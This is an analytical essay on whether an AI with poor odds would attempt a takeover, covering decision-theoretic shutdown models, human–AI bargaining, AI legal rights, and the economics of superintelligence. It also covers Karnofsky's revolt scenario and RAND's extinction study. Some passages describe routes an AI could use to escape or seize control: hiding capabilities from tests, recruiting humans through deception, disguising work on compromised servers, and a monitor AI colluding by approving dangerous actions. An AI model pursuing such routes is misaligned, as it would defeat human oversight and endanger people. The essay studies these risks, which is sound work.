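Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today, expects a 60% chance next year and assigns failure a value of zero. If it has an 80% chance of surviving until then with its goals intact, waiting gives it a 48% chance of eventually succeeding, so it waits. If its developers plan to replace it and it has only a 5% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 3% chance of succeeding, so it does better by acting today.

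An AI that attempts a takeover with very low odds of success is probably unable to wait. It might also expect its odds to get worse, for example because developers are improving their security or a rival AI is about to overtake it.

### Adding failure to Saklakov's model

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI whose only reason to take over is to avoid shutdown. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns one unit of reward in each step that it is running. It values reward in the next step at a fraction $\gamma$ of reward now, called the discount factor, so a high $\gamma$ means a patient AI. If it cooperates, there is a probability $q$ in each step that humans shut it down for good. Cooperation is then worth

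$$1 + \gamma(1-q) + \gamma^2(1-q)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

If it confronts the humans instead, it gives up one step's reward and then runs forever in safety, which is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

less any cost of the conflict. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation 99. The AI should therefore fight unless the conflict would cost it more than 48.75, about half of everything it could gain. Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or institutional measures, a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default.

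But he assumes that confrontation always succeeds, to keep the analysis simple. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $p$, that failure is worth zero, and that the conflict itself doesn't reduce the payoff. The AI in this example should then fight only if $99p$ is more than 50.25, the value of cooperation, so the break-even probability is about 51%. If the risk of shutdown is 10% per step, cooperation is worth only 9.17 and the break-even probability falls to about 9%. The table gives the results for other values.

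| Discount factor | 0.1% shutdown risk per step | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never fights | never fights | 58% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 51% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% | 1% |

An AI that "never fights" is so impatient that it cares more about the one step of reward it would give up by fighting than about its future safety. A very patient AI, by contrast, will accept terrible odds, because even a small risk of shutdown in each step makes it almost certain that humans will shut it down eventually. So in this model, a more patient AI is more likely to attempt a takeover that will probably fail, although people often associate patience with waiting for a better chance.

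Waiting never helps in Saklakov's model, because the AI's chance of success is always 100%. He notes that waiting might help if the AI's chances improved with time. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 has a 60% chance of success now and will have a 90% chance in ten steps. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, fighting now is worth 59 and waiting is worth 82, so it waits. If the risk is 10% per step, waiting is worth 34, so it fights now.

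Saklakov also argues that if people can see that an AI would gain by confronting them, they will try to shut it down first, so a stable peace is impossible. A low enough chance of success could restore the peace, and Saklakov briefly mentions controls so extensive that the AI would know it was going to fail. However, a policy of shutting AIs down more readily can provoke them. With a discount factor of 0.99, an AI that has a 30% chance of success cooperates if the risk of shutdown is 1% per step but fights if the risk is 10%. Raising the risk to 10% helps only if the policy also brings the AI's chance of success below 9%.

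The model probably overstates this danger by assuming that the risk of shutdown is the same however the AI behaves. That assumption fits a developer that retires every AI on a schedule, but if developers shut down only the AIs that misbehave, an AI can protect itself by behaving well. In another respect, the model probably understates the danger, because it assumes that an AI gains only safety from taking over. An AI that also wanted the world's resources would accept worse odds than those in the table.

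### Useful power may not be worth pursuing

Several philosophers object to the standard argument for takeover on the grounds that an agent can find power useful without finding it worth pursuing. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad observes that money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

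Gallow's objection depends on the costs and the chance of failure, so it weakens as success gets easier. Thorstad's applies even if success is certain, since for him a successful robbery is worse than no robbery ($S$ is less than $B$). He argues that the standard argument depends on the claim that many intelligent agents would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, which is much stronger than the claim that power is useful. He says most people don't want to rule the world, and not just because they would expect to fail.

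Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism and thinks his 2021 report somewhat neglected the details of an AI's options and incentives. But he has replied that people who would never try to start a billion-dollar company would still cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If takeover is that easy, Gallow's objection no longer applies.

Dung answers another philosopher, Sharadin, in a similar way. Sharadin argues that seizing extreme power has drawbacks and that moderate power might serve most goals just as well. *Misalignment or misuse?* recounts Dung's reply that disempowering humanity would bring an AI very large benefits, and that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy, which would keep the drawbacks small. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an AI could seek power alongside more direct ways of achieving its goal, just as people who need water to stay alive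 also look after their health.

Dung's reply may well be right about an AI that is far superior to humans. It doesn't help with an AI that would probably lose, since failure would leave that AI much worse off unless it has little to lose. For such an AI, Gallow's objection shows only that we need to compare $p$ with the break-even probability, and which is higher depends on the case.

Tarsney's 2025 analysis shows that we can conclude little about whether an AI would attempt a takeover that will probably fail unless we know its goals. He proves that if greatly increasing its power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent would accept some sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to do so. But the proof doesn't establish how small the risk must be. For an AI that wants only one paperclip and almost certainly has it, the largest acceptable risk may be one in a million.

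He also explains why agents with different goals want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise any single outcome to a 25% chance, with the other nine sharing the remaining 75% equally. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees that it will be satisfied, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets a 25% chance of that outcome instead of the 11% it would have after ruling out another. So no single ranking of the two positions by power predicts what every agent would choose.

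Similarly, an agent that is easy to please probably does quite well under human control, so it would need a high chance of success to attempt a takeover. One that is hard to please gets almost nothing from cooperating and might try even if the chance was small.

Tarsney thinks nearly any agent would be tempted by a good chance at near-absolute power, unless it already had a very good alternative or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world with many strong actors, like the present one, even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is risky. He says that in such a world we may learn relatively little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that power is useful. He thinks the most interesting probability to calculate would be the probability that an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating this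 requires assumptions about the agent's goals and what it stands to lose.

### How much lower odds reduce the risk

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most AIs would share certain drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI would weigh cooperation against a takeover attempt that might succeed or fail, and the less likely it was to succeed, the better cooperation would look.

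The size of this effect depends on how break-even probabilities vary among the AIs that people might build. Suppose that they lie evenly between 0 and 1, and that each AI knows its own chance of success, $p$. The AIs that try are those with a break-even probability below $p$, so the chance that a given AI tries is also $p$. The chance that it tries and succeeds is

$$p \times p = p^2.$$

Halving the odds therefore quarters the risk. If $p$ falls from 60% to 30%, the chance of a takeover falls from 36% to 9%.

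There is some basis for assuming an even spread. Tarsney mentions the possibility of drawing the value of each outcome independently and at random between 0 and 1. Suppose that success gives the AI its favourite outcome, worth 1, and consider only AIs that would rather cooperate than fail. The value of cooperating is then equally likely to fall anywhere between the value of failure and 1. The break-even probability is the fraction of the way from the value of failure to 1 at which the value of cooperating falls, so it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

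But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and a different spread of break-even probabilities would give a different answer. If most misaligned AIs expected their developers to replace them soon and had break-even probabilities below 5%, halving the chance of success from 40% to 20% would deter very few of them, so it would cut the risk by only a little more than half. If they all had a break-even probability of 30%, the same change would prevent every attempt.

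### AIs that overrate their chances

Overconfident AIs can make most of the takeover attempts even if AIs aren't overconfident on average. Suppose 300 AIs each have a true 10% chance of success, and their break-even probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If a hundred of them judge their chances correctly, on average 10 of those will try. If another hundred think they have a 2% chance, 2 will try, and if the last hundred think they have an 18% chance, 18 will try. The AIs that overrate their chances are a third of the total but make 60% of the attempts, each of which has only a 10% chance of working. If all 300 had a break-even probability of 15%, only the AIs that overrated their chances would try.

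If AIs tend to overestimate their chances, they will also make more attempts. If break-even probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the chance that a given AI takes over is its estimated chance of success multiplied by its true chance. An AI that has a 10% chance of success but believes it has 40% is therefore four times as likely to take over as one that knows its chance is 10% (4% instead of 1%).

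Existing language models tend to overestimate their chances of success. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than models that don't, and sometimes did worse. Most models could tell to some extent which tasks they were more likely to complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, though Claude models were an exception.

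A takeover would presumably take many steps too. If a future AI's confidence similarly grew along the way, it might begin with something small and easy to abandon, and then continue after a better judge of its chances would have stopped.

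## Would an AI with poor odds bargain instead of fighting?

Even an AI that would probably lose a fight has something to bargain with, because people would suffer losses in defeating it. Countries with conflicting interests are often in the same position, and most of their disputes don't end in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions two rational sides can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and destructive fight, so the fact that wars still happen needs explaining.

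The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little risk, and much stronger ones because they would have as little reason to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants. An AI with poor but real odds of taking over falls in the wide range between them.

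### The range of possible deals

Let everything the two sides are fighting over be worth 1. The AI wins a war with probability $p$ and then takes all of it, and war costs the AI $c_A$ and humans $c_H$ whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth $p - c_A$ to the AI and $1 - p - c_H$ to humans. The AI will accept any share $x$ worth more to it than fighting, and humans will give up any share that leaves them better off than fighting would, so both sides accept a deal if

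$$p - c_A < x < p + c_H.$$

Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 0.05 of what is at stake. Both sides would do better than they could expect to do in a war if the AI got any share between 0.05 and 0.15. If they settle on 0.08, the AI gets 0.08 instead of an expected 0.05, and humans get 0.92 instead of an expected 0.85. An AI that already has more than 0.05 has no reason to fight, since it would need a better than 10% chance of winning to break even.

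The lower the AI's chance of winning, the less humans have to concede to avoid a war. If its chance were 4%, fighting would be worth −0.01 to it, so it would stay at peace even if offered nothing. At 50%, humans would have to give up at least 0.45. But low odds don't widen the range of deals both sides would accept. The width of that range is the two sides' combined losses from war, 0.1 in this example, because that is what they save by not fighting.

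Now suppose that the AI thinks it has a 40% chance, while humans still think it has 10%. The AI wants more than 0.35 and humans won't go above 0.15, so there is no deal. A deal is possible only if

$$p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{humans}} < c_A + c_H,$$

and here the gap between the estimates is 0.3 while the costs add up to 0.1. If the estimates were the other way round, with the AI expecting 10% and humans fearing 40%, any share from 0.05 to 0.45 would work. So low odds that both sides know about favour a settlement, and disagreement favours war when each side rates its own chances more highly than the other side does.

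A mistake by humans can also prevent a deal. If they are sure that the AI can't win, they will offer it less than 0.05, but an AI that correctly puts its chance at 10% will want more than that.

Goldstein uses a slightly different version in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources. If it destroys 20%, an AI with a 10% chance of winning expects 0.08 of the resources from fighting and humans expect 0.72, so a bargain could give the AI any share from 0.08 to 0.28. Humans bear most of the expected damage in this version because they will probably own whatever is left. A weak AI might therefore demand a share considerably larger than its odds of winning.

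### Why the two sides might disagree about the odds

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war. Countries can count each other's tanks, and many have fought each other before, but nobody has fought a war against AIs, and scores on multiple-choice tests don't show how likely an AI would be to win one. Much of the fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory, and some human weapons, such as nerve gas, wouldn't damage a data centre. AIs also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and people can't identify their plans by examining their internal workings.

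Goldstein recognises that the two sides could be equally uncertain and still arrive at the same estimate. But he expects AIs and humans to analyse evidence differently, and people to be overconfident because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real adversary. Researchers have also measured overconfidence in current language models, which would add to the problem if it carried over to estimates of this kind.

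Each side may also have reasons to mislead the other. In ordinary bargaining, a country gains by exaggerating its strength. An AI might do this too, but if it expects people to shut down anything dangerous, it has a reason to look weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this case. In the model, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it, and they rely on tests that detect concealment with probability $\eta$. If continuing is worth $V$ to the AI, it hides its abilities whenever it loses less than $(1-\eta)V$ by hiding them. For example, if the tests catch 60% of concealment and continuing is worth 10, the AI will hide its abilities if it loses less than 4 by doing so.

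When highly capable AIs are not too common, they all hide their capabilities, including well-aligned ones that value continuing to exist. People then can't learn from capability tests which AIs are highly capable. This makes it hard to establish that an AI's odds of a successful takeover are low, and it leads people to offer too little to an AI that is hiding its strength.

### Striking first because the AI's odds are rising

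A deal can fail even if both sides know the odds exactly. Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power, which gives the side losing power a reason to fight before it gets weaker. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with an AI. There are two rounds, with resources worth 1 in each, and a war in the first round decides who gets the resources in both. War costs each side 0.05. The AI's chance of winning is 10% now and will be 60% in the second round. If humans attack now, they can expect

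$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.05 = 1.75.$$

If humans wait, they can keep at most 1 in the first round. In the second round the AI won't accept less than 0.55, which leaves at most 0.45 for humans. Waiting is worth at most 1.45 to humans, so they attack.

The AI would much rather avoid a war now, which is worth only 0.15 to it. It would therefore promise to take no more than 0.2 over both rounds, and humans would be better off with the remaining 1.8 than with a war. But the AI will have no reason to keep its promise once it is stronger.

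An AI's poor odds today make the problem worse, because they make attacking more attractive to humans. If the AI's present chance of winning were 30% instead of 10%, attacking would be worth only 1.35 to humans, and they could do better by waiting. The most dangerous case is an AI that would probably lose now but probably win later, because humans would then have both a reason to attack and a good chance of winning. An AI that expected this might attack first despite its poor odds, since it would have little to lose.

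The size of the shift matters too. If the AI's chance rose only from 10% to 25%, waiting could be worth up to 1.8 to humans, and they would have no need to attack. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon showing that rational sides may be able to keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually. He worries that AI's power won't grow gradually, because systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly as they get bigger and might eventually improve themselves. He suggests capping increases in capability and limiting the use of AI to improve AI.

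Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to an off switch immediately becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use it. If people let an AI improve itself, they have to trust it afterwards. Control of an off switch also can't be divided between the two sides. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the difficulty with indivisible goods is again commitment, so they aren't a separate cause of war. Two sides could draw lots for such a good and avoid the damage of fighting, if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

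Mohseni finds a similar problem that doesn't involve war. In his two-period model, humans can halt the move to more capable, independent AI after the first period and keep the bargain they already have. They halt if they expect a worse bargain later, even when some later division would have left both sides better off. The AI could prevent this loss by committing to a share in advance, but the commitment would have to bind an AI that may eventually be clever enough to get around it.

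### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, mostly explains how a war escalates once it has started. Focal points are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries use them to limit wars without negotiating. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same.

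Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

It's hard to see what would give humans and AIs that confidence. A promise to spare civilians works best when both sides have civilians, and AIs may have none. Their data centres may also be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

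In the simple bargaining model, though, the fear of total war makes a settlement easier. If each side expected to lose 0.2 from a war instead of 0.05, the range of deals both would accept would be four times as wide. The lack of focal points is therefore a good reason to expect a war between humans and AIs to be terrible, but a weaker reason to expect one to start.

### Compromise, trade and legal rights

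Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that even an AI that could win a violent takeover would usually do better to compromise, since it could also get rich lawfully. War wastes resources, and the AI might lose. If humans are very weak, they are no threat, so the AI has less to gain by defeating them. Barnett also expects many competing AIs with comparable power, so an AI that tried to seize everything would have to fight other AIs as well as people.

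The risk of losing matters most to an AI with poor odds. Critics reply that, for a strong AI, the waste of war may be trivial compared with the prize. An AI that hopes to use the resources of the solar system might not mind spending fifty years rebuilding after a war on Earth. In the bargaining model, if each side's losses from war equal only 0.1% of the prize's value, the range of deals both would accept is 0.2% of that value wide. Deals still exist, but the two sides will fail to agree on one if the AI's estimate of its own odds is more than 0.2 percentage points above the humans' estimate.

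Critics also point out that even weak humans could be a threat if they could build a rival AI. They add that an AI with a temporary lead might have to use it quickly, because it would be hard to hand over much power peacefully within a few years. Barnett accepts that this last problem is serious, but he thinks flexible institutions would help, including legal rights that give AIs less reason to revolt.

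Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a detailed case for such rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and human-level AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace to mutual conflict. A right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection that some animals have, would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can.

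These rights are meant to make a long series of small trades possible. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to an AI and a successful attack would be worth 15 once. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 values the trades at $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so it keeps trading even if an attack would certainly succeed. Poor odds give it even less reason to attack. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next year values the trades at only about 1. Property rights would give that AI little reason to keep trading unless it could keep its property after being replaced, or at least leave it to a cause it cared about.

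Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. Their proposal therefore covers roughly the same middle range of capability as Goldstein's war model.

### When a superintelligence would trade instead of stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) extends the argument to AIs that people can't punish or escape. His superintelligence doesn't care about humans, but they have the zinc it wants for making paperclips. He starts with an AI that the government can still punish and then makes humans' position steadily worse.

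| Humans' position | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs humans less than putting up with it |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's area | Takes some of the zinc | The AI is patient enough |
| They can't punish it or leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
| It has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough to wait for delivery |

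The calculation is the same whether the AI is taking some of the zinc to stop people from leaving or taxing people who are trapped. If it steals everything, it gets a large amount $S$ now but only a small amount $s$ in each later period, because people leave or stop producing. If it takes a moderate amount $T$, it can do so every time. With a discount factor of $\delta$, moderation pays if

$$\delta \geq \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

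For example, if $S$ is 10, $T$ is 6 and $s$ is 2, any discount factor of at least 0.5 is enough. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it needn't die of old age. In the last case, humans produce only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay people before they will produce it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But he is mainly concerned with how much an AI would take, and much of what he counts as avoiding catastrophe would still be an AI takeover. He calls the AI that taxes people a "rational autocrat", and he says the same reasoning would lead an AI that enslaved people to keep them healthy and educated. If people could never regain control, many would call that an existential catastrophe. Only the case in which humans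 can punish the AI clearly describes an AI that refrains from taking over because it expects to lose.

The model also depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson argues that even if the AI could make zinc better than we can, it would leave the zinc to us because its time might be more valuable elsewhere, say in designing spacecraft. *AGI & War*, a short forum post, explains why trade might not remain the better option. It responds to the argument that powerful countries today prefer trading with weak ones to destroying them. If the United States conquered Mexico, it would lose much of Mexico's value, which comes from its people's work. Once AI can do that work cheaply, most of the value will be in land, minerals and machines, which are easier to steal, and a conqueror could replace the workers with copies of its own AI.

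In Thompson's formula, theft then no longer reduces later output. If the AI can still produce 10 in every period after taking everything, $s$ is also 10, and taxation is never better than theft, however patient the AI is. Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But such an AI may still want people's land, which would give it a reason to steal.

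Cheap labour makes conquest more rewarding but no more likely to succeed. An AI that would probably lose could still prefer a settlement, though it would presumably ask for land and machines instead of wages.

### Peace can still leave humans worse off

A bargain has to leave each side better off than a war would, but it can still leave humans worse off than they were before AI existed. In the first example in this section, humans gave up between 5% and 15% of everything to an AI with a 10% chance of winning. They would still come out ahead if AI had made the world at least 18% richer, but nothing in the model ensures this.

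Mohseni makes this comparison with the world before AI. In his model, an AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. An AI that doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them will give them at most a share $1-\theta$ of all resources, because their help is worth no more than that.

Humans may not need a large share. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people could live as well as before on a quarter of them. An AI that is 60% independent would be willing to leave people up to 40%, so both sides can gain. At 80% independence, it would leave them at most 20%, which is too little for them to live as well as before. Being able to hurt the AI would improve humans' bargaining position. If they could destroy a tenth of its potential output when talks broke down, the most it would be willing to leave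 them would rise from 20% to 30%.

People can also get a bad deal from an AI that still needs them, if it has most of the bargaining power. Mohseni models the welfare humans get from a share $x$ of resources as $1-e^{-sx}$, where $s$ is the productivity of those resources. Before AI, humans have everything and $s$ is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. Suppose AI raises $s$ to 4, people need a 10% share to keep working, and a breakdown in talks would leave them with half their original welfare, or about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give them only the 10%, which gives them a welfare of about 0.33. They accept because this is slightly better than a breakdown, and they end up at peace with about half the welfare they started with.

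Competition between AIs, which Barnett relies on, raises the human share to at most $1-\theta$. The share falls when people compete with each other, because groups that can supply the same labour or chips undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if talks failed. A small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere could still do well while everyone else loses.

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni shows that if the AI's goals are insatiable, the concern required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable. He assumes that the goals are insatiable and that human leverage will shrink as AI improves. He agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it can get what it wants without taking anything from them. He also agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited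 goals has little reason to harm people who want only to consume. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and it would need to care about them somewhat to allow that.

He thinks laws have the same problem. Salib and Goldstein's contracts hold only while the AI gains more from trading with humans than from breaking the contracts, and trade loses its value to the AI as it stops needing people. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. American horses benefited from working with humans until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, after which most of the horse population disappeared.

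Mohseni's model follows an AI from depending on people to no longer needing them, and its bleakest results are about the late stages. An AI that would probably lose a fight is likely to be at an earlier stage, when people can still seriously damage it and may still supply its chips and electricity. People could get good terms from it then, but Mohseni thinks they should also use that time to build ways to enforce those terms once it is stronger.

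## How likely is it that one attempt, or one of many, succeeds?

The bargaining examples included an assumed chance that an AI would win, but nobody knows how to measure that chance. Some people expect it to be high because there would be so many AIs, or because one of them might get far ahead of everyone else. Others expect it to be low because the AI would have to beat other AIs as well as eight billion people.

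### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His argument assumes that the AIs can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely, want to overthrow humanity, and work together.

His argument starts with computing power. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can also run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes about $10^{30}$ operations, and running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

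$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years},$$

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so there might soon be billions of them.

These figures are rough, but the argument can hold even if they are far off. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would still be about 30 million copies. One reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that once the AI had proved useful, someone would probably spend the same amount again to run it.

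People could still turn off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment to rent property and servers for them. Or they could exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. From a secure base, they could build weapons and break into other computers until they were ready. He compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed revolts until they see a chance to rise together.

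He doesn't think running only a few AIs would solve the problem, because most of the world's computers would then be available for an escaped AI to fill with copies of itself.

There is good reason to think a revolt could succeed if nearly every AI joined it. But Karnofsky assumes that they would join, and his reply to the idea that a balance of power would protect people depends on that assumption. Having powerful AIs spread across many companies and governments protects people only if some of the AIs stay on their side. When a reader asked why AIs would cooperate with each other, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer, but that AIs trained in similar ways might well have more in common with each other than with humans.

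Current models have shown a little evidence of cooperation. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes an agent that publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same cybersecurity challenge. Other agents later found and reused account credentials it had left behind. However, those agents had the same task. In a revolt, AIs from different developers would have to risk being shut down for a victory they would then have to share.

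### Whether one AI could get far ahead

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need allies. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", though not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have this advantage if progress were extremely fast, as in Bostrom's argument.

Carlsmith's main reason is that slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world before the first superintelligence appeared. Some of them would belong to the superintelligence's developer, which could have put large numbers of them to work on improving its cybersecurity, looking for holes in its monitoring and supervising the new system. Carlsmith also thinks it is unclear how much of an advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than people. The large numbers of AIs that make Karnofsky's revolt so dangerous could therefore help the defence,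 if those AIs stayed loyal.

Rival developers would probably be close behind as well. How much protection this gives depends on how AI improves. Carlsmith mentions a very simple model in which progress speeds up so sharply that even the smallest lead eventually becomes an enormous advantage. Suppose, for example, that an AI's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, and that a rival follows the same path six months later.

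| Time left for the leader | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 7 times |
| 3 days | about 61 times |

Under ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, a six-month lead would always put the leader ahead by the same multiple. Carlsmith doubts that the simple model would hold with more real-world detail, but it shows why a lead that seems unimportant now might matter a great deal later.

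The leading AI companies' current leads are fairly short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as the leading companies' closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This supports the view that the first very powerful AI would have strong competitors, at least if progress stayed gradual. But those competitors could also be attackers, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

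Carlsmith has doubts about a decisive strategic advantage, but not because he is confident in present security. He considers a superintelligence that barely qualifies as one, placed in today's world under reasonably competent guard and unable to improve itself further. His best guess is that it could easily break through our best efforts to contain it, and that several routes to takeover would then be quite plausible. He hopes better defences will exist before anyone builds such a system.

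### When the defenders are also AIs

Carlsmith's optimism about preventing a takeover by a single superintelligence depends on other powerful AIs stopping it. People could still lose control if those AIs joined the attack or merely stopped following instructions.

He therefore defines a broader danger, the "global vulnerability condition", in which humans keep control only because AIs choose not to seek power, because people actively restrict what the AIs can do, or both. An AI in a well-guarded data centre can put humanity in this condition if it would have a real chance of taking over without the guards. An AI that could stop its developers from retraining it, but couldn't escape or take over, would be a more local problem.

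Carlsmith thinks we are probably heading for global vulnerability if AI development continues. He treats how hard it would be to avoid losing control at that point as a separate question. Someone could accept his prediction and still think that any particular takeover attempt would probably fail.

He separates easy from non-easy power-seeking. He also distinguishes cases by how many AIs take part and whether they work together, which affects what success would require.

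| Who seeks power | What success requires | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | It can overcome people and every AI defending them | Close rivals and good monitoring |
| Several AIs working together | They are all willing to take part and able to coordinate | Different training methods and limits on communication |
| Several AIs acting separately | Enough of them turn against people at around the same time | Time to correct one AI before the next one acts |

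AIs can work together without exchanging messages. For example, an AI that is supposed to monitor another might approve an action it knows is dangerous because it expects the other to do its part. AIs might also turn against people separately. If people ask one company's model to help stop another company's, the first model might turn against them for its own reasons.

A joint attempt can draw on far more resources, but it can fail in more ways because the participants have to cooperate. Carlsmith asks why a large group of psychopaths doesn't team up to steal everything a man called Bob owns. The law is part of the reason, but they would also have to organise themselves, agree on Bob as the victim and share the proceeds. Misaligned AIs would have similar problems, and some might prefer a deal with a group of humans to one with other AIs.

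How similar the AIs are makes a large difference. Suppose that a takeover needs five AIs from different developers and that each has a 50% chance of being willing to join. If their goals are independent of each other, the chance that all five join is

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03.$$

But if they were all trained the same way, and either all have the same flaw or none do, the chance is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Karnofsky's assumption of cooperation is more plausible for copies of one model than for models from companies that use very different training methods.

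Some defences don't depend on AIs that might seek power. Carlsmith mentions AI systems that don't make plans, or that pursue only their current task. Checking code for hidden weaknesses, for instance, doesn't seem to require an AI with long-term goals. People might also have tools whose workings they can verify, and in some areas defence may be easier than attack.

### RAND's study of human extinction

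Killing everyone would be one way for an AI to take over. A team at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied whether an AI could do this, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining three ways AI might cause extinction.

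The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered an AI that a government had put in its chain of command, one that deceived leaders into launching, and one that took control of the weapons.

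A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't say whether this was likely but couldn't rule it out.

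**Heating the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team thought this was a true extinction threat, but The Sociable reports that they found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

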